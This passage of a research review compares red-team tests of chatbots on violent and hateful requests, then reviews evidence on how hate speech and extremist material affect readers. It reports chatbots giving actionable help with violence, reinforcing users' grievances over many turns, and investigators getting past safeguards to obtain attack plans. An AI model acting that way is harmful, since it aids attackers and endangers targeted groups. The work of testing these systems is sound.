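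Simulation makes it practical to repeat a scenario many times with every chatbot, whereas human analysts could manage only 18 conversations per system. But a language model playing an angry young man may not behave like one. It could be too articulate, or accept a gentle correction that a real person would resent. Checking the opening messages removes only some of this risk, because the later ones depend on the chatbot's replies.

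Elevate also scores whole conversations, which can change the result considerably. In the study by Dukić and colleagues, mainstream systems gave 54 higher-risk responses across 162 conversations. Based on the counts for each system, between 10 and 50 of those conversations contained at least one such response, so the failure rate was between 6% and 31% per conversation, compared with about 3% per response.

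### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The table sets out what each headline figure counts.

| Test | Who asked | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Killer Apps* | Researchers posing as 13-year-olds | Actionable assistance with violence | About 75% of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July | Testers asking single questions | Usable help beyond a web search | About a third of responses |
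| GAO | Investigators who bypassed safeguards | A feasible attack plan | 4 of 4 platforms |
| Dukić and colleagues | Analysts playing hateful users for ten turns | Clear support for harmful beliefs, or worse | 1 in 30 mainstream responses |

ChatGPT's results depended heavily on how each study defined failure. It helped in more than half of its responses in *Killer Apps* but gave no higher-risk responses in the tests by Dukić and colleagues. These results are compatible because a chatbot can recognise and reject a false claim, such as a conspiracy theory about Jews, and still provide a campus map if it doesn't connect that harmless request with earlier remarks.

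In all four tests, the testers tried to get a bad answer or posed as someone who might. The percentages therefore don't estimate how common harmful answers are in everyday use, which would depend mostly on how many people make such requests.

The results also date quickly. Developers have since updated or replaced the models tested in late 2025, as Google and OpenAI both pointed out in reply to *Killer Apps*. But a newer model is not always safer. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, spoke to New York City lawmakers in October 2026. According to *Center for Countering Digital Hate Tells New York City Council* (2026), the group said that OpenAI had called a new model safer when CCDH's own tests found worse results.

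Ahmed was there to support AI safety measures, and CCDH used the occasion to ask for donations. A campaigning organisation has a reason to choose alarming scenarios and publicise the worst answers. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to build its categories into their own testing, and Dukić and colleagues used their findings to argue for new British regulation. Companies have interests too. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped write AILuminate, and a chatbot's maker has a motive to call a test unrealistic. These interests are good reasons to examine the methods closely, but they do not show that any result is wrong.

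Rankings are easier to compare than rates. Claude ranked first or near the top in *Killer Apps*, Tech Against Terrorism's July test and the study by Dukić and colleagues, although the three used different prompts and definitions. However, GAO obtained attack plans from four platforms, including Claude. A chatbot that handles straightforward requests well may therefore still produce harmful content for a user who keeps trying.

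### Chatbot use before three attacks

Three attacks in 2025 are often cited as evidence that the danger is real. On January 1, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, and they released some of his questions. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. His use of the chatbot is well established, but nobody has shown that he needed it to carry out the attack.

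A teenage boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May. SOFX reports that a court convicted him of three counts of attempted murder in December 2025, but found that he was not criminally responsible because of his mental state and ordered psychiatric treatment. The evidence that he used AI is weaker than the evidence for the stabbings. Dukić and colleagues treat his use of it as fact, while Windeler and Rice say only that he may have used it in planning.

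The third attack was a shooting at Florida State University in April that killed two people. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and in Canada, where the Tumbler Ridge attack took place in February 2026. Windeler and Rice again say only that AI may have played a part in the Florida shooting. The authorities describe how the gunman prepared, but they do not say whether the chatbot's answers changed what he was able to do.

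Tech Against Terrorism says AI served as an operational assistant in more than 30 public cases of terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. That total includes everyone killed in those cases, including any who would have died without the chatbot's help. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News.

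## What exposure to hate speech does to readers and to the groups it attacks

Tests of chatbots do not show how hateful answers affect readers, and almost all the research on the effects of hate speech concerns things that people wrote or said. The largest synthesis, by Madriaza and colleagues, covers studies published up to December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Finding out whether a chatbot's words affect readers differently requires separate experiments.

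### What changed in people who saw hate speech

Madriaza and colleagues drew 101 effect sizes from 55 studies, 25 correlational and 30 experimental. In almost all of the studies, people came across hateful material as bystanders. The researchers excluded studies of people who had been attacked personally.

When at least two studies measured the same outcome, the reviewers combined them in a meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes and gives more weight to more precise studies. They ran 24 meta-analyses, most with only two or three studies. The table shows the main outcomes for which the interval excludes zero. A positive number means people who saw hate speech had more of the outcome.

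| Outcome | Type of study | d | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes toward the group attacked | Experiments | 0.414 | 0.005 to 0.824 | 8 |
| Negative attitudes toward the group attacked | Correlational | 0.322 | 0.140 to 0.504 | 2 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | −0.308 | −0.559 to −0.058 | 2 |
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 1.105 | 0.797 to 1.423 | 2 |
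| Depressive symptoms | Correlational | 0.271 | 0.011 to 0.530 | 5 |
| Life satisfaction | Correlational | −0.186 | −0.279 to −0.093 | 3 |
| Sense that society has become more fearful | Correlational | 0.206 | 0.147 to 0.264 | 5 |
| Violent behaviour offline | Correlational | 0.470 | 0.328 to 0.612 | 2 |

The review's abstract gives the figure for fear as −0.206, which is outside the reported interval of 0.147 to 0.264. The results table has +0.206, so the minus sign is a misprint. All five samples come from one survey project, which asked people in France, Spain, Finland, Norway and the United States whether their society was more fearful than before a terrorist attack.

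The result for negative attitudes, which rests on the most experiments, is an average difference of 0.414 standard deviations between exposed and unexposed people. If attitudes in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, a randomly chosen exposed person has about a 62% chance of being more negative than a randomly chosen unexposed person. This is the share of a standard bell curve below 0.414/√2, where √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two people's scores. The chance would be 50% if exposure made no difference. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to chances of about 50% and 72%.

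Even this average depends heavily on one experiment, on 96 mostly white Americans, which found a much larger effect than the others. Without it, the average drops to 0.189, with an interval from −0.143 to 0.520. Madriaza and colleagues also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to shelve null ones. They used trim and fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing and adds estimated results for them. It added four, which changed the average to −0.114, with an interval from −0.546 to 0.318.

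The reviewers caution that such corrections need at least ten studies, so −0.114 is not a better estimate than 0.414. But both checks reduce the effect and give intervals that include zero. Results also varied so much across the experiments that the true effect in a new, similar study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.054 to 1.882. Hate speech probably worsens some readers' attitudes, but these data are not enough to establish how much, or for whom. The review's claim to have demonstrated adverse effects "confidently" is stronger than its checks support, especially as only 8 of the 22 randomised experiments described a sound method of random assignment.

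The very large effect on depressive symptoms comes from two experiments with only 187 people in total. One studied Black Americans who saw social media posts attacking Black people. The other, a thesis, studied 69 heterosexual and gay American men and did not assign them at random. Few studies in this field follow people over time, so the effect may be low mood soon after reading rather than lasting illness. The five surveys found a link about a quarter as large, and the causation could run the other way.

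The figure for violent behaviour comes from two surveys, one of about 6,000 young people in Belgium and one of 1,585 American children with an average age of 13. Madriaza and colleagues converted correlations to d with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²). Converting back gives an r of about 0.23, so exposure statistically accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in violence. Neither survey shows whether the exposure or the violence came first. A violent teenager might look for hateful websites, or have friends who share links to them.

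Some outcomes were measured in only one study, and a few of those figures are hard to believe. In an experiment with 715 people in Kuwait, exposure to hateful reader comments reduced support for freedom of expression by a reported 5.5 standard deviations (d = 5.5). An effect that large would mean the two groups' opinions hardly overlapped.

### What did not change, or could not be measured well

The review found no clear effect on many other outcomes.

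| Outcome | Type of study | d | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for political violence | Experiments | 0.081 | −0.122 to 0.284 | 2 |
| Approval of the hateful content | Experiments | 1.932 | −0.831 to 4.695 | 2 |
| Aversion to the hateful content | Experiments | 0.031 | −1.219 to 1.280 | 2 |
| Negative emotions toward the group attacked | Experiments | 0.014 | −0.283 to 0.310 | 4 |
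| Anxiety around members of that group | Experiments | 0.920 | −0.289 to 2.129 | 2 |
| Feeling discriminated against | Experiments | 0.346 | −0.298 to 0.989 | 3 |
| Willingness to resist hate speech | Experiments | 0.063 | −0.754 to 0.881 | 2 |
| Intention to discriminate | Correlational | 0.145 | −0.536 to 0.827 | 2 |
| Hate crimes in an area | Comparison of areas | −0.016 | −0.094 to 0.063 | 2 |

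Two of the lower limits here correct what are almost certainly typing errors in the review. It prints −2.283 for negative emotions and −2.98 for feeling discriminated against, but an interval should extend equally far on both sides of its estimate.

Only a few of these results are good evidence that an effect is absent or small. The interval for hate crimes is narrow. The interval for support for political violence rules out a d much above 0.28, so brief exposure is unlikely to cause a large increase in that support, but it might cause a small one. The interval for approval of hateful content is so wide that it is compatible with almost any effect.

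The result on political violence also combines two experiments that tested different things. In one, Muslims in Austria saw anti-Muslim propaganda, so it tested whether people become more willing to support violence when their own group is attacked. The other used a general sample of young Americans. Neither tested material designed to recruit people to a violent movement, which separate research covers.

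Negative stereotypes rose (d = 0.28, interval −0.018 to 0.586, nine experiments) and positive attitudes fell (d = −0.227, three experiments), but both results were just short of statistical significance. Both are consistent with the result for negative attitudes, though correcting for publication bias reduces the stereotype effect to about zero.

### Desensitisation

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for how reading hate speech could change a person. One is that repeated exposure weakens the reader's emotional reaction, as seems to happen with violent films. Readers who are no longer shocked by abuse would then feel less sympathy for its targets and keep a greater distance from them.

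*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports an experiment on Polish students, which Pacific Standard describes in *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*. The researchers told 75 undergraduates that they were judging the look and readability of five pages from internet forums. For about half the students, one of the five comments on each page attacked a minority. All the students later rated how offensive they found 15 insulting statements and said whether they would accept members of various minorities as a co-worker, neighbour or relative. Those who had seen the hateful comments found the statements less offensive and were less willing to accept minorities.

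Madriaza and colleagues report this experiment with the opposite conclusion. They list a d of −0.469 for intention to discriminate and describe it as a decrease. Most likely, the students' scale measured acceptance, so a lower score meant more prejudice, and the reviewers read the scale backwards.

One weakness of the experiment is that a student who has just read five vicious comments may rate the next insult as mild by comparison, without having become harder to shock. The researchers' surveys of 1,007 adults and 682 teenagers partly address this, because people who said they often encountered hate speech also found it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive were more prejudiced. But among adults who were equally sensitive to hate speech, those who encountered it more often were less prejudiced. The researchers could not explain this result, according to The Journalist's Resource's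 *Hate speech breeds hate, says new research* (2017).

Two of the same researchers later helped look for desensitisation in the brain. For *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 30 Polish adults. Half read comments attacking Arab and Muslim migrants, and the other half read complaints about politics and the economy. Everyone then read short stories about Polish and Arab men, some of whom were in pain. In the group that had read hateful comments, the stories about pain produced less activity in a region on the right side of the brain that is active when people consider what others think and feel. The drop was the same for Polish and Arab characters, which may suggest a general numbing rather than a loss of sympathy for Arabs alone.

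This is weak evidence because each group had only 15 people. Participants' ratings of their own empathy did not differ significantly either, averaging 3.23 out of 4 after hateful comments and 3.55 after the others.

In a much larger experiment, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025, *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*) asked 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to act as moderators and judge eight invented social media posts each. Participants rated the later posts as less hateful than the first, as desensitisation would predict, but they also became more inclined to delete them, which complicates that explanation. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer questions about free speech before or after this task. Those who answered afterwards were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions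 in public. In Germany, they were also about 5 points less likely to endorse an anti-Muslim statement.

So people can find hate speech less striking without becoming more sympathetic to it. The results may differ from those of the Polish experiment because Munzert and colleagues asked participants to judge the posts, which reminds them that hate speech is a problem, while the Polish students thought they were assessing web design. All the effects were small (d below 0.25).

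### Perceived norms

Another explanation is that readers treat other people's comments as information about what is acceptable. Someone who sees a thread full of contempt for refugees may conclude that most people talk this way and that nobody will object.

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, built a German internet forum and invited 180 people to comment on pictures about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and poverty. They varied the comments already there. One group saw a mixture of friendly, neutral and hostile comments. A second saw only friendly and neutral comments, and a third saw only friendly ones, with no sign in either case that anything was missing. A fourth group saw hostile comments followed by replies that criticised them, such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

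In Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's experiment, participants were significantly less likely to write something hateful when the researchers had removed the hostile comments and left the neutral ones. The researchers infer that people are influenced more by what others do than by seeing others rebuked. However, the experiment measured what people wrote, and people can refrain from writing hateful comments without becoming less prejudiced.

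Other evidence on norms is weaker. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) surveyed Polish adults twice, six months apart. Frequent users of social media saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal, and were more prejudiced, than people who got their news from traditional media. People choose their own news sources, so the prejudice may have come first. Madriaza and colleagues also pooled two studies of "hate contagion", one covering 33 million messages on the social network Gab and the other about 5,000 YouTube comments. Hateful comments tended to follow other hateful comments (d = 0.509, interval 0.034 to 0.984). Neither study accounted for other causes, such as a news event that angered many users at once.

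If the norms explanation is right, removing hateful comments should reduce hate speech elsewhere too. In *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues (2022) found only two trials of online measures that they could combine, including the one on the German forum. The average effect was g = −0.134, and they judged the evidence insufficient. Their abstract gives an interval from −0.321 to −0.054, which would exclude zero. But the upper limit appears to be another sign error, because an interval centred on −0.134 should end near +0.054.

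Norms also affect how this research applies to chatbots. A reader can't learn what other people think from a chatbot's private answer, but might still take it as a sign of what is normal to say.

### Threat to identity

Hate speech can threaten something that members of the targeted group value about themselves. According to *Hate Speech*, a survey of psychological research, people draw part of their identity and self-respect from the groups they belong to. An insult to Muslims in general may therefore feel personal to a Muslim reader.

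Madriaza and colleagues include two experiments from a 2010 doctoral thesis by Brinson, who exposed American Muslims, and separately non-Muslims, to hostile media content about Muslims. Trust between the two groups fell (the trust result in the first table). The Muslim participants' collective self-esteem, meaning how highly they valued their own group, hardly changed (an effect of −0.014, with an interval from −0.369 to 0.341). Among the Muslim participants, hate speech seems to have affected what they expected from other people more than what they thought of themselves.

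There is little evidence on targeted groups, as only 10 of the 55 studies specifically exposed members of a minority. In the surveys on depressive symptoms, the link was stronger in minority samples (0.327) than in others (0.184), but there were only five surveys, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result on feeling discriminated against is also unclear. Madriaza and colleagues suggest that some people encounter hate speech so often that one more example has no effect. If so, a brief experiment would not detect the harm that had already accumulated.

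A text can also affect majority readers by presenting the group as a threat to them. *Hate Speech* cites an experiment by Esses, Medianu and Lawson, who found that describing immigrants as a source of disease led people to feel contempt for them and see them as less than human. The book also reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when some politicians spoke of a "China virus", Asian restaurants in areas that supported Donald Trump lost more customers than other restaurants.

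### Facebook in Germany and radio in Rwanda

Laboratory experiments cannot show whether hate speech leads to attacks, because no researcher could ethically allow an attack to happen. Economists have instead looked for chance events that exposed some places to hateful material but not others.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 4,466 German municipalities between 2015 and 2017, when many refugees were arriving. They measured hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used Facebook. Heavy Facebook use might be common in towns that were already hostile, so they also examined internet and Facebook outages. During outages, the link largely disappeared, which is hard to explain unless social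 media itself played some part.

Critics focused on how the study measured Facebook use. Facebook does not publish figures for each town, so Müller and Schwarz used substitutes, including the number of local people active on Nutella's German Facebook page, who may not be typical users. The study also has no data on whether any attacker had read a hateful post. It suggests that social media helped turn hostility into violence at particular times and places, not that Facebook created the hostility.

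Madriaza and colleagues' pooled average for hate crimes was almost exactly zero, which seems to contradict this. They list three studies of hate crime, including the German one, but pooled only two, and their tables do not show which. They also tested a simpler claim, that places that produce more hateful posts have more hate crimes. That claim could be false even if national waves of hostility do more damage where more people are online.

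The most extreme case is Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM encouraged the killing of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to others nearby, regardless of local politics. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference to estimate the station's influence, comparing how many people from each village were later prosecuted for taking part in the violence. He attributed about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as killing spread from villages with reception to their neighbours.

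The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier been more sceptical after interviewing convicted perpetrators. Most said they were recruited face to face, and he concluded that radio had only marginal effects, such as helping leaders coordinate and reinforcing what local organisers were already saying. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an effect of 10% means that other causes account for most of the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott also measured where people could receive the station, not who listened, and relied on prosecutions to count participants.

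RTLM was broadcasting during a massacre that the government and its militias were already organising. We can't infer from its effect what an insulting post would do in a peaceful country, much less what a chatbot's answer would do to its one reader. *Hate Speech* also reports a finding by Matsumoto and colleagues that violence tended to follow three to six months after politicians' speeches expressed anger, contempt and disgust toward another group. The speeches may not have caused the violence, since leaders who are already planning violence have a reason to give such speeches.

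### Moderators and labellers

Most people see hate speech occasionally, but content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, read it as part of their job. In 2024, the social network X reported that people were involved in removing all but 0.25% of the more than two million hateful posts it took down; automated systems handled the rest alone. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking moderation work to distress, burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Much of that research covers moderators who see violent images as well as text, so it does not isolate the effect of hate speech.

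Data labellers do similar work for AI companies. They read harmful text and sort it into categories so that developers can train classifiers on the labelled examples. This has helped make chatbots less hateful for users, but it has concentrated the exposure on a small number of workers. In 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had labelled descriptions of abuse and violence for OpenAI, and that those it interviewed felt mentally scarred. Such interviews don't establish how common the harm is.

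HateBuffer is a tool meant to protect moderators by changing what they see. It covers the name of the group under attack with a grey box and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model. Moderators can click to see the original words. Park and colleagues tested it on 80 people, who acted as moderators for an invented news site and reviewed comments from a Korean hate speech dataset. One group saw the original comments, a second saw them with the target hidden, a third saw them with the offensive phrases softened, and a fourth used the full tool.

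The groups with modified comments rated the hate as less severe, but they did not report better moods or less fatigue than the group that saw the originals. In interviews, though, many of them described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the worst comments. The tool did not make their decisions less accurate. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and the two groups with softened phrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments.

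One simulated session may be too short to produce the fatigue that the tool is meant to prevent, and 20 people per group may be too few to detect a modest benefit. The result may also reflect a difference between words and pictures. Earlier studies found that moderators felt better when software blurred disturbing images or turned them grey, because that removes much of what is upsetting. A polite paraphrase of the claim that women are too stupid to vote still contains that claim, and the moderator has to understand it to do the job.

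## What exposure to extremist and violent material does

Madriaza and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing hate speech increases people's support for political violence. Propaganda for a violent movement might do more, because its makers design it to win that support. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) pooled 4 experimental and 49 observational studies in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* They separate cognitive radicalization, which means supporting, justifying or being willing to use violence for a cause, from behavioral radicalization, which means taking part in it. Their searches ended in August 2020, so the studies cover news, films, websites and social media but not today's chatbots.

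### A single exposure

In the experiments, researchers showed some participants material that might increase support for violence and showed others something neutral. Across 12 samples with 3,196 people, the average effect on cognitive radicalization was g = 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.19, which includes zero. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the material would score above about 53% of those who did not.

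Most of the material was mild. One study used violent or neutral political messages, another used positive or negative news stories, and a third used clips from action films and broadcasts about protests. Only Shortland and colleagues showed real propaganda, an ISIS video of about six minutes, and their study included at most about a tenth of the participants. More experiments like theirs would raise an ethical problem, because researchers have good reason not to show people a video they expect to radicalise them.

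Two of the studies also measured trait aggression, a person's lasting tendency to be aggressive. For people high in this trait, Wolfowicz and colleagues report a small effect, g = 0.13, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. They took this figure from tests of whether exposure and trait aggression interact. Such tests measure how much the effect of exposure changes as trait aggression rises, so 0.13 may not be the effect on aggressive people.

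The average of 0.08 also combines two sets of results that disagree. In eight samples, researchers reported the average score of each group, and these gave an effect of 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29). In the other four, they reported only regression models, and these gave −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00). Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that 0.08 is probably too low. But judging by the studies' methods, the ISIS video belongs to the four samples with the negative average, so the 0.19 would cover only news stories and film clips, not propaganda. The negative average is also doubtful, because when a regression includes an interaction between exposure and aggression, its estimate for exposure may apply only to people at one level of aggression, such as the lowest.

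### Exposure in everyday life

Most of the observational studies are surveys of what people had seen and whether they thought violence for a cause was justified. The table shows some of the pooled correlations. "Passive" exposure means coming across radical content online, and "active" exposure means seeking it out or engaging with it.

| Media use | Type of radicalization | r | 95% interval | Shared variance | Studies |
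|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Cognitive | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.09 | Under 0.1% | 14 |
| Time spent online | Cognitive | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.3% | 7 |
| Passive exposure | Cognitive | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 5.8% | 9 |
| Active exposure | Cognitive | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 4.8% | 3 |
| Passive exposure | Behavioral | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 5.3% | 4 |
| Active exposure | Behavioral | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.36 | 7.8% | 5 |

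The correlation between passive exposure and cognitive radicalization is 0.24. Squaring it gives their shared variance, 0.058, so differences in exposure statistically account for about 6% of the differences in people's support for violence. Other factors, including errors in the questionnaires, account for the remaining 94%.

The kind of content people saw mattered much more than how long they spent online. In the studies of passive exposure, the correlation was 0.28 for radical content but 0.10 for content that was only violent. Two Belgian studies of 2,189 young people found a similar pattern for active exposure. Seeking information about radical groups had the strongest link with radical views (0.31), followed by reading the magazines of Al-Qaeda (0.29) and ISIS (0.27). Watching beheading videos had the weakest link (0.16), perhaps because some teenagers watch them out of curiosity or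 on a dare.

The figure of 0.23 for passive exposure and behavioral radicalization is less reliable than it looks. Two of the four results behind it were for general social media use, and the two for radical content averaged 0.17. Comparisons between terrorists and other people also gave a lower figure (0.13) than surveys in which people reported their own political violence (0.32), although the difference was only marginally significant. Much of what people report in such surveys falls well short of terrorism.

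### Why the correlations exceed the experimental effect

The formula that Madriaza and colleagues used converts an r of 0.24 to a d of about 0.49, six times the experimental effect of 0.08. One likely reason for the difference is selection, meaning that people who already favour a cause look for its material. *PROTOCOL*, the plan that Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2021) published for their review, cites interviews in which many former extremists said they had looked for radical content and groups online.

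Most of the surveys cannot detect this because they don't show whether exposure or radicalization came first. In 45 of the studies, researchers measured both at the same time. Memory can add to the problem, since people who care about a movement are more likely to remember seeing its videos.

A third factor can also produce both exposure and radical views. Young men and people with low self-control are more likely to come across radical content, and may be more drawn to violence for reasons unrelated to that content. For general exposure to news and violent media, the correlation with cognitive radicalization was 0.11 in the eight results that did not adjust for other characteristics, and zero in the three that did. Wolfowicz and colleagues could not make the same comparison for radical content.

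None of this proves that exposure is harmless, because the experiments and surveys also measured very different amounts of it. An experiment may last six minutes, while a survey respondent may have spent months on a forum where everyone praises the same attacker. According to social learning theory, the forum should have more effect, because people adopt a view when the messages they receive in its favour outweigh those against it, particularly when the messages are frequent and come from someone they value. A chatbot that reinforces a user's grievance over many turns, as some did in the study by Dukić and colleagues, also provides more repeated exposure than a single video.

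### Exposure or selection

Extremist material may change people in ways that one-off experiments are too short to show. Or it may mostly attract people who already agree with it or who have other traits that lead to violence. These two effects can also reinforce each other. *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict*, a 2025 opinion article, proposes that content introduces some people to extremism and hardens the views of others, who then look for more. That model is plausible, but it would fit almost any correlation between exposure and radical views.

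In a British survey, *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* (2024), Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues compared people who seek out material supporting violence for political, religious or social goals with people who only come across it. They asked 1,495 adults about 23 kinds of contact with such material. About 39% had come across it online by accident, and 14% had searched for it. They sorted people with similar answers into six groups, then compared how willing each group was to take part in or support violent action, on a scale from 1 to 7.

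The group with almost no contact averaged 1.8. Two groups that mostly came across the material by accident averaged 2.1 and 2.4, and three groups that also sought it out averaged 2.8, 2.9 and 4.2. Selection would produce this pattern, since searching for the material is a sign of interest. But the groups with mostly accidental contact scored higher than the group with almost none. Exposure may have influenced them slightly, or they may have friends who share such material and approve of violence.

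Schumann and colleagues found no group that sought out the material without also coming across it by accident. This may explain why active and passive exposure have such similar correlations in the review. Many people who report accidental exposure also search for the material, so a correlation for "passive" exposure is still subject to selection effects.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw the material. Suppose two 19-year-olds have the same opinions, self-control and kinds of friends in January, and one then starts receiving recruitment videos every week. If exposure matters, people who receive the videos should, on average, support violence more by December than similar people who don't. If selection is the whole explanation, there should be no such gap, and opinions in January should predict who watches the videos later. Researchers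 would have to survey the same people several times, ideally with records of what they viewed. Chance differences in access, like the internet outages in the German study of attacks on refugees, could provide further evidence.

Wolfowicz and colleagues found only two longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. In Israel, Gvirsman and colleagues found that seeing violence in the media did not predict later radical attitudes once they accounted for earlier attitudes and exposure. In a study of 216 people in Hong Kong, Zhu and colleagues found that online political and radical activity did predict later radical behaviour, even after similar adjustments. Posting and organising online is closer to radical behaviour than watching violence is, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

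A newer Austrian study, *A narrow gateway from misogyny to the far right* (2025), surveyed 1,522 social media users and later surveyed 1,033 of them again. Exposure to far-right content predicted none of the measures of radicalisation. Exposure to sexist content led to more contact with far-right content over time. It was also linked to far-right behaviour but not attitudes, which is odd if content works by changing beliefs first. The study is still the most direct evidence here against a simple exposure effect, although about a third of the participants dropped out, and those who radicalised may have been more likely to leave.

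*Radicalization and the internet*, a review of 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, still finds a lack of longitudinal and causal evidence. A research summary from the US Office of Justice Programs concludes that the internet helps people find violent extremist material and each other, but that its role as a direct cause of radicalization is unclear.

### Distress after violent images

Research on distress has better data. After the attacks of October 7, 2023, many Israelis saw uncensored videos of the killings. *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* reports that each additional unit of exposure to gory videos was associated with about 26% higher odds of post-traumatic stress disorder (odds ratio 1.259, interval 1.080 to 1.468). The estimate accounts for age, sex, socioeconomic status and religiosity, but people who were already anxious may have watched more of the videos.

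Another Israeli team had surveyed its participants in April 2022, eighteen months before the attacks. *The Psychological Impact of Digital Uncensored Violent Content Dissemination* reports that participants' earlier psychological and demographic characteristics predicted who later viewed uncensored material. But among 1,053 people, those who had seen more of it had more symptoms even after the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms, social media use and direct experience of the war. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with 1.29 more points on a symptom checklist (0.82 to 1.75), and the result held across 1,024 versions of the analysis.

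This is stronger evidence that exposure matters than any of the radicalization surveys provide. It is not conclusive, because people who became distressed after the attacks might then have looked for the videos, and a survey from 2022 could not record that. The outcome also differs from radicalization, since a video can horrify viewers without making them sympathize with the killers.

### Other risk factors

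A broader review, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), combined 127 studies from democratic countries and compared 101 factors linked to radical attitudes. Age, education and other background characteristics tended to have the weakest links, while psychological traits and factors that also predict ordinary crime had the strongest.

In the 2022 review, Wolfowicz and colleagues place exposure to radical content about halfway down this ranking for cognitive radicalization, but much higher for behavioral radicalization. Its correlations with behavioral radicalization, 0.23 and 0.28, are close to those for thrill-seeking (0.19), low self-control (0.28), having deviant friends (0.30) and holding radical views (0.30). With the narrower estimate of 0.17 for passive exposure, it would rank just below thrill-seeking.

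Exposure's high rank does not show that it is a cause, and the other correlations have similar weaknesses. The ranking is most useful for risk assessment, where officials need to know which signs accompany danger, not necessarily what produced it. Even then, most alarms would be false, because fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever act on them violently.

### The dispute over violent media and aggression

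Psychologists have had a similar argument about violent television, films and games for decades, with far more data. Craig Anderson, a leading researcher on one side, argues that violent media increase aggression by priming aggressive thoughts and feelings, which repetition then strengthens. Christopher Ferguson, a prominent critic of this view, argues that much of the correlation between violent media and aggression reflects who chooses such media. Boys, for example, tend to play violent games more than girls do and to be more physically aggressive.

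In *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior in Eastern and Western Countries* (2010), Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues pooled results from about 130,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Ferguson's *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015) pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.06. These correlations correspond to 3.6% and 0.4% of shared variance. The estimates differ partly because Ferguson gave more weight to results that adjust for other influences. Such adjustments can remove up to half of a correlation, as Wolfowicz and colleagues note.

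The two sides also disagree about publication bias. Anderson's team used trim and fill, the method that Madriaza and colleagues later used, and found little sign of missing studies. Ferguson and John Kilburn objected that journals had favoured positive results and that the unpublished studies Anderson's team had added were not a fair sample. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder then reanalysed the same data with newer methods in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (2017). They found substantial bias in the experiments, and correcting for it left a very small effect on aggressive behaviour. They found little bias in the survey correlations. Anderson and other colleagues replied that their own corrections reduced the effects without eliminating them.

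Wolfowicz and colleagues likewise found little publication bias in the correlations for radical content. Adjusting for it with the trim-and-fill method changed the correlation between passive exposure and cognitive radicalization only from 0.24 to 0.25. But this check cannot show that exposure causes radicalization, because even a complete set of published and unpublished surveys would not separate the effect of exposure from the tendency of people with radical views to seek out such content.

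Longitudinal studies have narrowed the dispute over games. In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression over Time* (2018), Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 young participants in total. Playing violent games predicted slightly more physical aggression later. The standardised effect was about 0.11 after adjusting for participants' initial aggression, and 0.08 after also adjusting for all the other characteristics the studies had measured. If the same pattern holds for radical content, its true effect is probably above zero but well below what a correlation of 0.24 suggests.

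## Whether a chatbot's words affect people differently

No published experiment or longitudinal study appears to have measured whether talking with a chatbot radicalizes people. Research on videos and websites cannot settle the question, because a chatbot can adapt to what a person says and answer their doubts. The closest evidence comes from experiments on propaganda articles, conspiracy theories and dislike of political opponents.

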